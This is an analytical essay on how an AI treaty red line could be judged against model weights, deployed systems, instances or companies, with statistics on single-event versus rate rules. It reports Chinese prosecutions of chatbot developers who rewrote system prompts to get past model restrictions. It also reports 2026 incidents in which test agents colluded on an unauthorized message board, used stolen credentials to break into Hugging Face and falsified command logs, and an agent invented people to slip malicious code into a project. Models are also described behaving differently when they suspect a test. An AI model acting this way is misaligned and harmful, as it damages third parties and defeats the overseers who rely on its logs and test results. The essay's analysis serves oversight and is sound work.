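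Zhou Xiaoyang, who represented one of the developers, blamed the underlying model. He told the South China Morning Post (*Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case*) that foreign models of the time were prone to pornographic responses, and that technical experts had supported this in their testimony. He argued that his client had edited the prompt to make the characters livelier and that the users had steered the conversations. But El País' *China abre la vía judicial para castigar a los creadores* (2026) describes customers who complained that the app itself often led the exchange towards explicit descriptions, frequently with violence or domination. The number of obscene chats can't settle this, because it measures how common they were, not who raised the subject.

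Zhou's argument about the foreign model is close to a claim that its weights were at fault. If he was right, the model's developer might have violated a rule that covered weights. That would not have cleared the app, because a deployer that chooses a model that tends to produce obscene text, tells it that explicit content is allowed and screens none of the output has still assembled a configuration that produces such text. The district court's finding is also compatible with Zhou's claim, because a model can produce such text occasionally without the altered prompts but *continuously* only with them.

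An experiment could have measured how much the prompts added, and Zhou did ask for experiments. But according to Zhang, Zhou wanted to verify whether identical prompts would *necessarily* lead to pornographic content. It was already largely clear from the police sample that they would not, since 71% of the chats were not obscene even with the developers' prompts in place. A negative result would not have contradicted the district court either, because the court's claim was about what would have happened without the prompts, and the requested experiment kept them.

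A better experiment would be to send the same model the same user messages twice, once with the developers' system prompt and once with a plain one. If 25% of the chats were obscene even with the plain prompt, the defense would have a good case that the developers' prompt had changed little. If the figure were 1%, the district court's finding would look well supported. The experiment would be imperfect because users were responding to the original replies, so their recorded messages may make no sense after different ones. It would also require the 2023 or early 2024 version of the foreign model, which its developer may no longer offer.

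When the appeal court adjourned the hearing on 14 January 2026, it wanted to consider whether authoritative experts should explain how the technology worked, according to the Beijing News reporter 刘 (2026), in *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变*. It held a second hearing on 21 May and issued a final judgment on 3 December, upholding the sentences of four years for one developer and 18 months for the other. Neither 刘 nor 扬子晚报 reports any reasoning by the appeal court on causation, or says whether anybody ran the experiments. As far as the public record shows, only the district court has explained how the prompts caused the content.

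The appeal court changed the offense from producing obscene materials for profit to producing *and disseminating* them. The authorities had disagreed about the charge from the start. As 刘 recounts, the police detained one of the developers for producing obscene material, the prosecutors approved the arrest for producing and disseminating it, and the indictment mentioned only dissemination. The district court convicted the developers of production instead, after finding that private chats between a user and an AI lacked the circulation typical of dissemination.

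The offense charged affects what a prosecutor has to prove about the model. Someone accused of production can reply that the text came from the foreign company's weights. That reply is much weaker against a charge of dissemination, because a bookseller who stocks obscene books written by others is still distributing them. The new wording may therefore have made the dispute over the underlying model matter less to the outcome, although the appeal court has not publicly said so.

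The South China Morning Post also reports a more basic objection from Yan Erpeng, a law professor at Hainan University. He thinks the developers supplied a tool and at most helped users generate pornography, and that punishing helpers is questionable when nobody charges the users. His objection is about who should answer for the content, so he could hold it even if he accepted every finding about what the system produced.

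### A second conviction

The AlienChat arrests seem to have made other companies more careful. According to the South China Morning Post, some developers extended their lists of sensitive words, strengthened their filters and invited users to try to get past them. But in July 2024, three months after the arrests, a programmer at a large Chinese game company came across a foreign pornographic chatbot and decided to build his own.

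法治日报's *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026) describes a programmer, surnamed Zheng, who formed a team with five other people. They bypassed a base model's restrictions on sexual content by rewriting system prompts, wrote character cards that steered the conversation, and added a function for generating images. The service opened on a foreign platform in January 2025 and earned about $24,000 before the police arrested the team that September. It had generated more than 370,000 still images and 6,000 animated ones. Examiners reviewed a random sample of 12,500 stills and all the animations, and classed more than 9,000 of the stills and more than 5,000 of the animations as obscene.

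A court in Yuyao, Zhejiang province, sentenced all six to prison terms ranging from three years and one month to three years and ten months. None appealed. Their main defense was that users had selected the characters and typed the instructions. The court answered that users could act only within a technical framework the defendants had built, so the defendants had substantive control over the output and their conduct was a direct cause of the obscene content.

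This reasoning relies much more on control than on a but-for comparison. The users' instructions were also a but-for cause, since no image would have appeared without them. The court treated the framework as decisive, so it could acknowledge what the users did and still convict the deployers. The argument would work just as well against the bookkeeping firm, which chose the tools, wrote the instruction and started all 400 copies. It would be less convincing against the maker of a general-purpose agent whose customer supplied the reckless instruction.

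The Yuyao court also came close to saying that the weights were not at fault. Zhu Zhanglin, the judge in charge of the case, explained that generative models usually have built-in safety filters and are not in themselves tools of crime. In her words, the defendants had "trained" a general tool into one that specialized in obscene material. The Xuhui court had described AlienChat in a similar way. Rewriting a system prompt is not training in the technical sense, because it leaves the weights unchanged and does not affect other customers of the same model. If a treaty used "train" this loosely, it would be hard to tell whether a breach lay in the weights or in the deployed system.

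In a Shanghai civil case, a user of an AI platform trained a LoRA, a small set of extra weights, to generate pictures of Medusa, a character from the series *Battle Through the Heavens*. According to the OECD's *Shanghai Court Rules User Liable for AI-Generated Copyright Infringement* (2025), an AI-generated summary, the court ordered the user to pay 50,000 yuan and did not hold the platform liable, because it had complied with its duty to take the images down. Under Sun and colleagues' definitions, the LoRA belongs to the model, so the fault lay partly in weights that the user had added. In all three cases, the person who had adapted the model was held responsible for the result, whether the adaptation was text or trained weights.

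### When the records are missing

Both criminal courts had plenty of chats or images to examine, but prosecutors will often have less. *AI 不雅影像黑产刑事风险解析与受害人维权指引*, a guide by the lawyer 徐 to cases of AI-generated pornography, describes suspects whose own computers do little more than send instructions. The images are generated on rented servers abroad, which also hold the generation logs and source files that would connect an image to a prompt. Investigators may find only traces in a browser cache, or not even those if the session was temporary.

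The defense can then argue that the open model produced the image by mistake, or that somebody else's malicious plug-in altered the output. In 徐's view, prosecutors who cannot establish an exclusive causal link between the prompt and the image may fail to meet the criminal standard of proof. In an intrusion case, prosecutors also have the logs from the victim's server, which show that somebody got in and perhaps from where, but not which weights, prompt or filter the attacking system was using.

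徐 suggests looking at the package a suspect distributed. A clean copy of an image generator reveals little about its seller's intentions, but a ready-to-run bundle that already contains a LoRA for undressing people in photographs reveals a great deal. Investigators can find the LoRA in the files without any server logs. For a red line, this kind of evidence falls between a charge against the weights and a charge against the deployed system. It identifies the exact configuration, as a charge against a system requires, and shows what that configuration was built to do, but not whether anyone used it that way.

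The Supreme People's Court's rules of September 2026 put the burden of producing records on the party that has them. According to Chang Tsi & Partners, a developer that denies infringement must produce the sources of its training data, records of the training process and an account of how the model operates. The firm reads this duty together with a separate rule on adverse inference, under which a court may hold missing evidence against the party that should have supplied it. National Law Review's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Issues First National Judicial Rules on AI Disputes* places the duty among the provisions on copyright, so the duty would not apply to a break-in.

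A treaty could borrow the idea, but it would need a different list of records. Training data and training logs are mostly evidence of how the weights were produced. For a charge against a system, the deployer would have to keep dated copies of the system's prompts, tool permissions and filter settings, along with logs of what its agents did. An adverse inference is also easier to justify when it leads to a shutdown order than when it leads to a prison sentence.

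### ChatGPT in Italy and Clearview

Some complaints about AI can be proved without showing any forbidden output. The Italian authority, for example, objected to the personal data that OpenAI used in training. That can be proved from how the weights were trained, without testing the chatbot's answers. Sun and colleagues treat training data as part of the model, and data that a product looks up while running as part of the system. On this view, the complaint concerned the model, although the order restricted only the service.

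Clearview AI used the same boundary as a defense, arguing that its facial recognition algorithm was separate from its database of face descriptions and was therefore a neutral model with no personal data in it. Under Sun and colleagues' definitions, the database does belong to the system, so a seller can remove it and leave the model intact. But Clearview had also trained its system on as many as three billion images, which the same definitions place within the scope of the model. The separation would therefore defend Clearview against a complaint about the photographs it searches, but not about the photographs it trained on.

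## Does a breach by some instances count against all copies?

All 400 of the bookkeeping firm's copies ran the same weights under the same reckless instruction, but only one broke in by guessing a password. Whether the break-in counts against the other 399 depends on what the copies had in common and on what that one copy encountered that the others didn't.

### What two copies share

Copies with the same weights, scaffold and system prompt can still differ in their context, which is the text each has received and produced so far. They may also differ in their memory (notes an agent saves and reads later) and in their permissions, such as the right to open a network connection.

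Two copies given the same input would produce practically the same output if the software also made the same random choices among likely next words. Because copies share the same weights, their behavior differs only through context and chance. So when one copy breaks into a system, any other copy in the same position would also have had some chance of doing so, though it is hard to decide what counts as the same position.

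If only one of the 400 copies ever reached a supplier's login page, the clean record of the other 399 would be no evidence in their favor. If all 400 reached such a page and 399 stopped there, the break-in would look rare. A copy without network access could not have broken into anything, but another copy's break-in would still be evidence about what their shared weights might do with access.

### The Hugging Face incident

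The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the largest known case of this kind. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. The company launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of these agents joined the attack, which lasted from 11 to 13 July.

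Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at the safety group Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and analyzed about 1,300 transcripts. They took no payment apart from free computing credits, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

About 95% of the attacking agents ran an unreleased research model, and about 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out a small contribution from other models. OpenAI names the same two models in its technical report and attributes most of the attack to the research model, which it had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents.

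Neither model ran in the form customers would use. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that block dangerous cyber requests because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. The agents also lacked the system prompts and automatic review of risky actions that OpenAI uses in its products.

Most of the attackers were looking for a way to fool the program that would score their work. According to OpenAI, 198 of the test's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

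### The agents that did not join

The share of agents that joined the attack depends on which agents are counted as having had the chance. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, which is about the lowest number that "tens of thousands" allows, 3.5% of them attacked Hugging Face. About 58% of the agents that used the board joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. Over 90% of those joined, though some perhaps only briefly.

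So at most about 50 of the roughly 500 board users who stayed out came from that group of 533. Many of the others had probably stopped running before the attack began, so their absence doesn't show restraint. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused outright because it considered the activity malicious. Another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

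The great majority of the agents never used the board, and Wijk and colleagues did not examine them. The figure of over 90% suggests that many would have joined if they had found the board, but the agents that did find it were not a random sample. OpenAI reports that participation could rise with task difficulty and with how much reasoning an agent could do, so an agent that had an easy task and could do little reasoning might have behaved differently.

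The two models' agents also seem to have joined the attack at different rates. A search for agents that had used the board returned 1,074 transcripts from the research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. If 5% of the 700 attackers ran Sol, about 35 of its 122 agents joined, or 29%, compared with about 62% for the research model. These estimates are rough because they rely on rounded figures, and the two models' agents may have been on the board at different times. Still, the difference is a reason not to apply a finding about one set of weights to another, even when the agents had the same kind of task and read the same messages.

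Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, and other copies of Sol had joined the attack. They found no case in which their own copies had lied to them but said they could not rule it out, partly because of what the attacking copies had done. They therefore treated the conduct of some copies as a reason to check the others, but not as proof that the others had also misbehaved, which seems about right.

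### Charging the instance, the weights, the test system or the company

The attack would clearly have violated the hypothetical rule against unauthorized entry, because Hugging Face had not authorized it. It is less clear what an adjudicator should identify as the violator.

Accusing a single instance of a breach requires a log that links the act to that running copy. OpenAI had such logs, and Wijk and colleagues traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages from the board to the exact action that posted them, and another six to a likely author. In about 7% of the transcripts, though, agents had falsified the record of at least one command. An accusation against an instance would also have come too late to achieve much. The 11 agents that did most to coordinate the attack had all stopped running by early on 12 July, eight days before OpenAI realized that its agents were involved. Deleting a stopped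 instance has no effect, and anyone with the weights can start another.

It isn't clear that the instance is the right subject. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers asks what a user is addressing when they talk to a model. The weights are one candidate, but they take part in many conversations at once. A copy on particular hardware is another, but a company can spread one conversation over several machines. Chalmers leans towards a virtual instance that persists through the conversation. A persona, the character that a model presents, could appear in many such instances. The Hugging Face agents would be hard to classify on any of these views. One passed its notes to a later agent with the same task, which took a similar name and continued the work. Another lost part of its memory in a technical reset and then came across messages of its own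 that it didn't remember sending. An adjudicator can usually leave the question open, because they can use a log to connect an act to a run whether or not the run is a subject. The question would matter more if the rule required intent.

Whether the weights breach a red line depends on which test conditions the rule permits. The research model would fail if the rule permitted tests with reduced safeguards, impossible tasks and messages from other agents. OpenAI also found that the model's probing of systems outside its tasks became more frequent during part of its training, which had sometimes rewarded such behavior. If training put that tendency into the weights, every copy has it, including copies that never reached the board. But if a breach by any copy counted against all copies, OpenAI would also have had to withdraw GPT-5.6 Sol, a public product, because of what some 35 copies did in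 a test without its usual safeguards.

A charge against the test system would avoid this, since it would cover only the configuration OpenAI was running in July, which the company has the records to prove. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its production harness and system prompt could reduce the tendency to compromise outside infrastructure more than 100-fold. This is good evidence that the configuration mattered, although it comes from the company with the most to gain from that conclusion. OpenAI's report attributes the result to the ChatGPT harness in one place and to the harness of Codex, its programming agent, in another, and does not identify the model tested.

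The message board is a problem for this charge. Under Sun and colleagues' definitions, a system's configuration excludes anything that exists only while the system runs. The agents, not OpenAI, created the board during the test, so a complete description of the configuration at launch would omit something that strongly affected whether an agent joined the attack.

Charging OpenAI would not require deciding what one copy's conduct implies about another. The company launched all the agents, held both sets of weights and chose the safeguards. It also had a warning on 27 June, when its security staff traced suspicious activity to an earlier ExploitGym run in which agents were using an improvised message board. The staff on call advised that the run did not have to stop. An adjudicator could find fault with that decision without examining any of the models, so the finding would not help another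 company judge whether it could safely run the same weights. The finding would also be harder to make if an outside contractor had run the test.

### Conduct that took a group

Much of the conduct depended on the exchange between the agents, which none of these charges directly addresses. According to Wijk and colleagues, participation among agents on the board rose rapidly from about 20% to over 90% after one agent showed that an attack could work. Another agent organized hundreds of others and sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results could help the rest.

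Wijk and colleagues believe that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. They add that it is hard to know how difficult these milestones were without more experiments, and that the group never found the general method of cheating it was looking for. Agents were already looking for ways around their impossible tasks when they found the board, so the tendency to cheat did not originate there.

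Most of the attackers were not just following orders. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found that 97 wanted information about the scoring program, while only 25 had an assignment from another agent or were following a division of labor. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these labels carefully. If the labels are roughly right, most of the agents joined because they had the same problem and had read about the same apparent solution.

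This affects how much the 700 attackers prove about the weights. Each could read what the others had done, so their decisions were not independent, and an adjudicator who counted them as 700 separate trials would overstate the evidence. But a laboratory that tests one copy at a time could pass a model whose copies break into computers once they can communicate. To cover such cases, the rule's permitted test conditions would have to include running many copies together that can exchange messages. OpenAI does not say whether the agents in its later experiments could exchange messages.

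A charge against the group would need a rule for which agents belong to it. A reasonable rule would include any agent that knew about the attack on Hugging Face and then did something to advance it, such as supplying stolen credentials to the others without using them itself. Reading the message board can't be enough, because the agent that refused to take part had read it too. Posting on the board is also a poor criterion, because many early messages were about the agents' own tasks and came before anyone had found a way to attack Hugging Face.

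The most natural remedy against a group of agents is to cut the connection between its members, as OpenAI's staff did on 20 July when they disabled 311 software repositories that agents had used for their messages. This can work where withdrawing a model would not. On 19 July, according to OpenAI, agents running a different unreleased model found material that earlier agents had left in shared storage and used it to regain access to one of the company's systems. Locking up the research model would not have prevented this, because the later agents ran on other weights. Whoever launched the agents has to answer for a breach, because the group itself has no money or legal existence and dissolves when the runs end.

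### What OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI's own response came closest to a finding against the research model's weights. OpenAI reports that by 23 July it had shut down all work involving the model's family and locked down the weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. OpenAI (2026) announced on 28 July that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted researchers' access to it. A day later it shut down another checkpoint, a saved version of the weights, that it had since identified in the same family. A remedy against weights only works if the developer knows where all the copies are, which was difficult to establish even for OpenAI, which had never released them.

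The evidence for the quarantine comes almost entirely from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues could not query the research model, and OpenAI told them its own researchers could not use it either. This is consistent with a quarantine, but an outsider's lack of access does not prove that no copy is running.

OpenAI did not withdraw GPT-5.6 Sol, which was still publicly available when Wijk and colleagues published their report on 26 August. Treating the two models differently is defensible, because the research model did most of the damage and customers get Sol with safeguards. But giving up the research model also cost OpenAI much less than withdrawing Sol would have, because nobody was paying for the research model.

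### Identifiers for agents

The victim of an attack may not know whose agents are responsible. When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it did not know which model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI made the connection four days later, after the two companies found they were looking at some of the same stolen credentials.

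Agent identifiers could shorten such a search. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes giving each instance, such as a single chat session, an identifier linked to information about the system behind it. The paper compares this to aircraft identifiers, which pick out one particular Boeing 747 and also lead to information about others of the same type. An adjudicator could use the link to find other copies with the same configuration as the instance that broke in, and order the deployer to stop them all. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) adds identity binding, which ties an agent to a person or company, and certification, which lets others check claims about an agent's properties or behavior.

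A digitally signed identifier can prove that the holder of a certain key sent a message, but not which weights were running unless someone trustworthy has checked. It also doesn't show whether other copies would have done the same.

The agents on the message board built a small version of this themselves. On 13 July, one of them accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an action that nobody wanted. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 19 agents then published cryptographic keys and used them to sign 429 messages. The signatures could show that different messages came from the holder of the same key. But the keys were not tied to any identity outside the board, and at least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

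A more serious weakness is that an intruder has no reason to present its identifier. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used real users' credentials, so checking those accounts would have pointed to the wrong people. Anyone who runs downloaded weights can also leave the identifier out or make one up, and the bookkeeping firm might never have given its 400 copies any. A host could attach an identifier to every outgoing connection, where the agent cannot alter it, and keep a private record of which customer each identifier belongs to. The supplier could then at least find out whom to ask, unless the agent was working from a computer it had hijacked.

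## How many occurrences make a breach?

One of the bookkeeping firm's 400 copies broke in. If a single break-in counts as a breach, the firm has breached the red line whatever the other 399 copies did. If the rule instead limits how often break-ins may happen, an adjudicator has to decide whether one in 400 is too many, and how far to trust a rate based on one event.

### Why the same input can give different outputs

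A model assigns probabilities to the possible next fragments of its output, and software usually picks one at random in proportion to those probabilities. If the model gives a 2% probability to a fragment that starts a password guess at a login page, about one in 50 copies with exactly the same text in front of them will start guessing. Each choice affects later ones, so two runs that differ in one word can end up doing entirely different things.

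A deployer can set the temperature to zero, which makes the software always take the most probable fragment, but small differences can remain. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can slightly change the result, and that order may depend on how many other requests the server is handling. If two fragments are almost equally probable, the rounding can change which one the software takes. An agent also gets different inputs as it works, because websites change and connections fail.

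Testing at zero temperature can be misleading. The password guess with a 2% probability would never appear in the test, but it would appear regularly in a product that runs at a higher temperature. Running the same prompt 300 times at zero temperature would also reveal little more than running it once.

### One event or a rate

Under a **single-event rule**, the first occurrence of the forbidden behavior is a breach. Under a **rate rule**, a breach requires the behavior to occur in more than a stated share of runs, such as one in 10,000.

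Rules that a single event can breach suit deployed systems, instances and the companies responsible for them, because the accusation concerns something that happened at a particular time, and one reliable log can prove it. If one of 400 copies carries out a break-in, the clean record of the other 399 may be a reason for a lighter penalty, but the break-in is still a breach.

A rule that counts a single occurrence as a breach is poorly suited to model weights. At ordinary settings, a model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text, so almost any capable model would eventually write a break-in command if testers ran it often enough. If one failure put the weights in breach, the result would depend largely on how long the testers kept going. A useful claim about weights is therefore about frequency, for example that the model breaks in more often than the rule allows when given certain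 prompts and tools and run at a certain temperature.

The arithmetic shows how quickly rare behavior becomes likely. If each run has a probability *p* of producing the behavior and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one event in *N* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. For a one-in-a-million behavior:

| Runs | Chance of at least one event |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
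| 10,000,000 | 99.995% |

A million runs produce one event on average, but the chance of at least one event is only 63%, because some sets of a million runs contain two or three events and others contain none.

A rate rule also has to specify what to count. In the police sample from AlienChat, 29% of chat segments were obscene, but 94% of users had at least one obscene segment. A company would prefer to count by segment, and could lower its rate further by cutting each chat into shorter segments.

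### What a clean test proves

When a test finds nothing, the true rate may still be above zero. To find the highest rate reasonably compatible with that result, statisticians solve (1 − *p*)^*N* = 0.05, where *p* is the rate at which *N* runs would have only a 5% chance of producing no events. For 300 runs, *p* is 0.99%. Dividing three by the number of runs gives nearly the same figure, so supporting a claim of "less than one in a million" takes about three million runs with no events.

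OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a real example from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. When the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, it falsified none in 20,000 runs. By the same arithmetic, the true rate under that prompt is probably below 0.015%. Apollo warned against reading much into such low rates, partly because Astra often mentioned in its reasoning that it was being tested. If the model behaves differently when it suspects a test, extra runs would not fix that problem.

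The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. Suppose the 300 runs use only 15 prompts, 20 times each. If each prompt triggers the behavior either every time or never, the test amounts to 15 independent runs. A clean result would then be compatible with a rate as high as 18%.

Most cases lie in between. Statisticians measure how alike runs within a group are with a correlation *ρ*, which ranges from 0 (no more alike than runs from different groups) to 1 (always the same result). For *N* runs in groups of *m*, the effective number of runs is roughly *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*). With *ρ* = 0.2 and groups of 20, the 300 runs carry about as much information as 62 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1% to nearly 5%. Agents that read each other's messages, as the Hugging Face attackers did, also produce correlated results, even if every agent starts with a different prompt.

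Suppose the limit is 1% and 300 independent runs produce a few events. Even one event raises the upper bound to about 1.6%, so a developer who has to prove compliance fails. An accuser who has to prove a breach to the same standard needs at least seven events, because a model exactly at the limit would produce six or more about 8% of the time. With one to six events, whoever bears the burden of proof loses. The IDAIS scientists propose putting that burden on developers, who would then lose all of these cases.

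Developers could also abuse a rate rule by repeating the test and submitting only the best result. A model with a 1% chance of breaking in on each run has a 4.9% chance of completing 300 runs without a break-in. If its developer may take the 300-run test 20 times, the chance of at least one test without a break-in rises to 63%. A rate rule would have to require developers to register every test before they run it and to report all the results.

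### AISI's 122 runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. The institute ran the test 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organizations.

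That is 8.2% of the runs. If they were independent, a standard method (the Wilson interval) would put the underlying rate between about 4.5% and 14.4%. But the combined figure belongs to no particular model:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Rate | 95% interval if runs were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
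| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | up to 8% |

Mythos 5's rate looks higher than Sol's, though the intervals overlap slightly. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. In several runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the permitted scope. The prompt can't explain all the misbehavior, because some agents misbehaved even with the right instructions.

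AISI recorded 19 actions in the 10 runs, but says they came mainly from one sustained line of activity by a Mythos 5 agent. An adjudicator could therefore count 19 breaches, 10, or only a few. The agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. That attempt might not break the rule against entering a computer without authorization, so 8.2% should not be read as a rate of break-ins.

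The agents may also not have been told clearly where to stop. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks in scope and named several systems as out of scope, but it did not explain how agents could use the open internet. A company charged with a breach would raise this in its defense, but the defense would be weak under the hypothetical rule, because only the computer's owner can give permission, whatever the tester's instructions were.

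AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block misuse, and had deliberately given the agents internet access. It says that the models were not commercially available in those configurations and that there is no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. The 10 runs are therefore direct evidence of a breach by the test system, and evidence of a breach by the weights if the rule permits testing without filters. They do not prove a breach by the public products, which would require an event from a product as customers receive it or a test with its safeguards on.

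### Simulated attacks by GPT-6 Astra

AISI then built a simulation based on incidents of this kind, in which other language models simulated the internet and the tested models could not reach any real system. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. The cyber classifiers were off again, and AISI noted that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behavior. As with the July runs, the result counts against the weights more than against the product.

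Even for the weights, 29.2% is only the rate under one set of conditions. Two sources give counts from before and after AISI made the limits of the task more explicit. The first pair comes from OpenAI, the second from Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*:

| Instructions to Astra | Runs with the behavior | Rate | 95% interval if runs were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access not mentioned in the scope | 60 of 499 | 12% | 9.5% to 15% |
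| Internet access more explicitly ruled out | 2 of 500 | 0.4% | 0.1% to 1.4% |
| Earlier instructions | 26 of 50 | 52% | 39% to 65% |
| Anything not listed is out of scope | 4 of 49 | 8% | 3% to 19% |

A change of wording cut the rate by a factor of 30 in the first pair and about six in the second, where the final rate was far higher than in the first. The two pairs probably differ in scenarios or in what counted as an attack, since their starting rates are also far apart. Under a limit of 1%, Astra would clearly fail with the last set of instructions. With the second set, its measured rate would be below the limit, but 500 runs would be too few to prove compliance.

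The ranking of the two OpenAI models also depends on the test. OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks from its own staff's use of Codex, with the production harness and system prompt but simulated tools. An automated monitor flagged serious misconduct by Astra in 34 tasks (0.063%) and by Sol in 73 (0.135%). In one of Astra's cases, the model extracted a service's secret credential and used it to read messages without asking. So Astra did worse than Sol in AISI's simulation and better in OpenAI's. Both results can be correct, because a difficult hacking challenge gives a model incentives for misconduct that ordinary programming mostly doesn't.

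OpenAI's simulation is closer to the public product, although the company was evaluating itself and the flags cover much more than break-ins. Even at the lower rate of 0.063%, a million such tasks would produce about 630 flags.

Simulated attacks also may not predict real ones. Astra frequently considered that its environment might be fake, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in it. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that nobody could be hurt, the tests would be much weaker evidence of how it would behave in a real environment. But OpenAI also reports that in earlier incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described real environments as simulated before going out of scope. A model's belief that it is in a simulation is therefore a weak safeguard.

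### Zero tolerance

The simplest argument for a single-event rule is that any other rule permits some of the conduct it is supposed to forbid. Under a limit of one break-in per million runs, a service that handles a billion runs a year could break into 1,000 computers in that year without breaching the line. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a red line is a prohibition without exceptions.

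The severity of a single event matters too. Malicious code in a popular software project can reach everyone who installs it, so one successful attempt can do widespread harm even if the average rate is low. AISI writes that in several of the July cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. A single-event rule is also easier to apply, because an adjudicator doesn't have to decide how to define a run or whether the runs were independent.

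If one occurrence is enough for a breach, a company that runs its system more often is more likely to commit one, even if its system is no worse. Suppose two companies' systems each break in once per million runs. The company that performs 10,000 runs has a 1% chance of a breach, while the one that performs ten million is almost certain to commit one. It seems reasonable to hold the larger company responsible, despite the objection that this punishes scale, because it will also have about ten victims, while the smaller one will probably have none. The objection is stronger if the finding is meant to show whose model is worse. If 1,000 small firms shared the same ten million runs equally, about ten would be in breach and the other 990 would look careful, though all of them used the same system.

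A second objection is that zero tolerance penalizes thorough testing. If a model misbehaves in one run out of 1,000 on average, a laboratory that performs 100 runs has a 9.5% chance of detecting it, and one that performs 5,000 has a 99.3% chance. If any failure in testing counted as a breach, the laboratory that ran fewer tests would usually pass. Almost every other laboratory might fail. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that AISI found every model it tested tried to cheat at least sometimes in its cyber evaluations.

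Searching old records carries a similar risk, because a company that never searched would have nothing to disclose. After its models reached real systems during tests, Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that an earlier scan had flagged for signs of internet access. The review found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as serious. Dividing four by 9.2 million would not give a useful rate, because all four incidents came from evaluations built by one partner, whose misconfigured environment had connected the models to the internet.

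Drafters could answer much of the testing objection by applying the single-event rule only to acts that reach real people or computers. Simulated attacks would then count as evidence of how often the behaviour occurs. AISI's July runs would still fall under the rule, and AISI, a government safety institute, could be charged because it had deployed the agents. It stopped the runs within about an hour of the alarm, notified those affected and published an account. Under a sensible rule, the penalty would reflect that response. Otherwise, other institutes might choose to examine their own tests less closely.

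### Numerical limits

Stuart Russell, a contributor to the World Economic Forum's list, has argued for numerical safety limits on AI like those in nuclear power, where an operator must show that a serious accident is less likely than a set figure. Such a limit suits model weights because it is already defined in terms of frequency. It can also be stricter for worse outcomes, and developers can know before release how much evidence they will need.

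The main objection is that nobody can test very low rates directly. To support a limit of one break-in per 100 million runs, a developer would need about 300 million independent runs without a break-in. At ten minutes each, these would take 10,000 parallel copies roughly seven months. A large company could perhaps afford that, but it would also have to find hundreds of millions of tasks that resemble what customers will ask for. It could test for outcomes such as a real attack on a power grid only in simulation, which the model might detect.

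Nuclear engineers estimate the rate of rare accidents by measuring how often pumps and valves fail, then calculating how often enough of them would fail together to cause an accident. Nobody can yet break a model's weights into parts with known failure rates, but a similar calculation is sometimes possible for a deployed system. If the model attempts a break-in once in 1,000 runs and a filter misses one attempt in 1,000, an attempt will get past the filter once in a million runs on average, provided that the two failures are unrelated. If the model tends to attempt break-ins when it has found a way to disguise them, the filter will miss more than one in 1,000 and the true rate will be higher.

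Russell's general position is that developers who cannot give such guarantees should not release the system. Under a strict numerical limit, this could keep every current frontier model off the market. Whether that is a flaw in the proposal or its purpose depends on how dangerous one thinks those models are.

### Forecasting rare behavior

Researchers can also try to predict rare behavior from smaller tests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) starts from the fact that some prompts are far more likely than others to produce a given harmful output. In a deployment with a million queries, most of the danger may come from the single worst query, which a test with 1,000 queries will probably not include.

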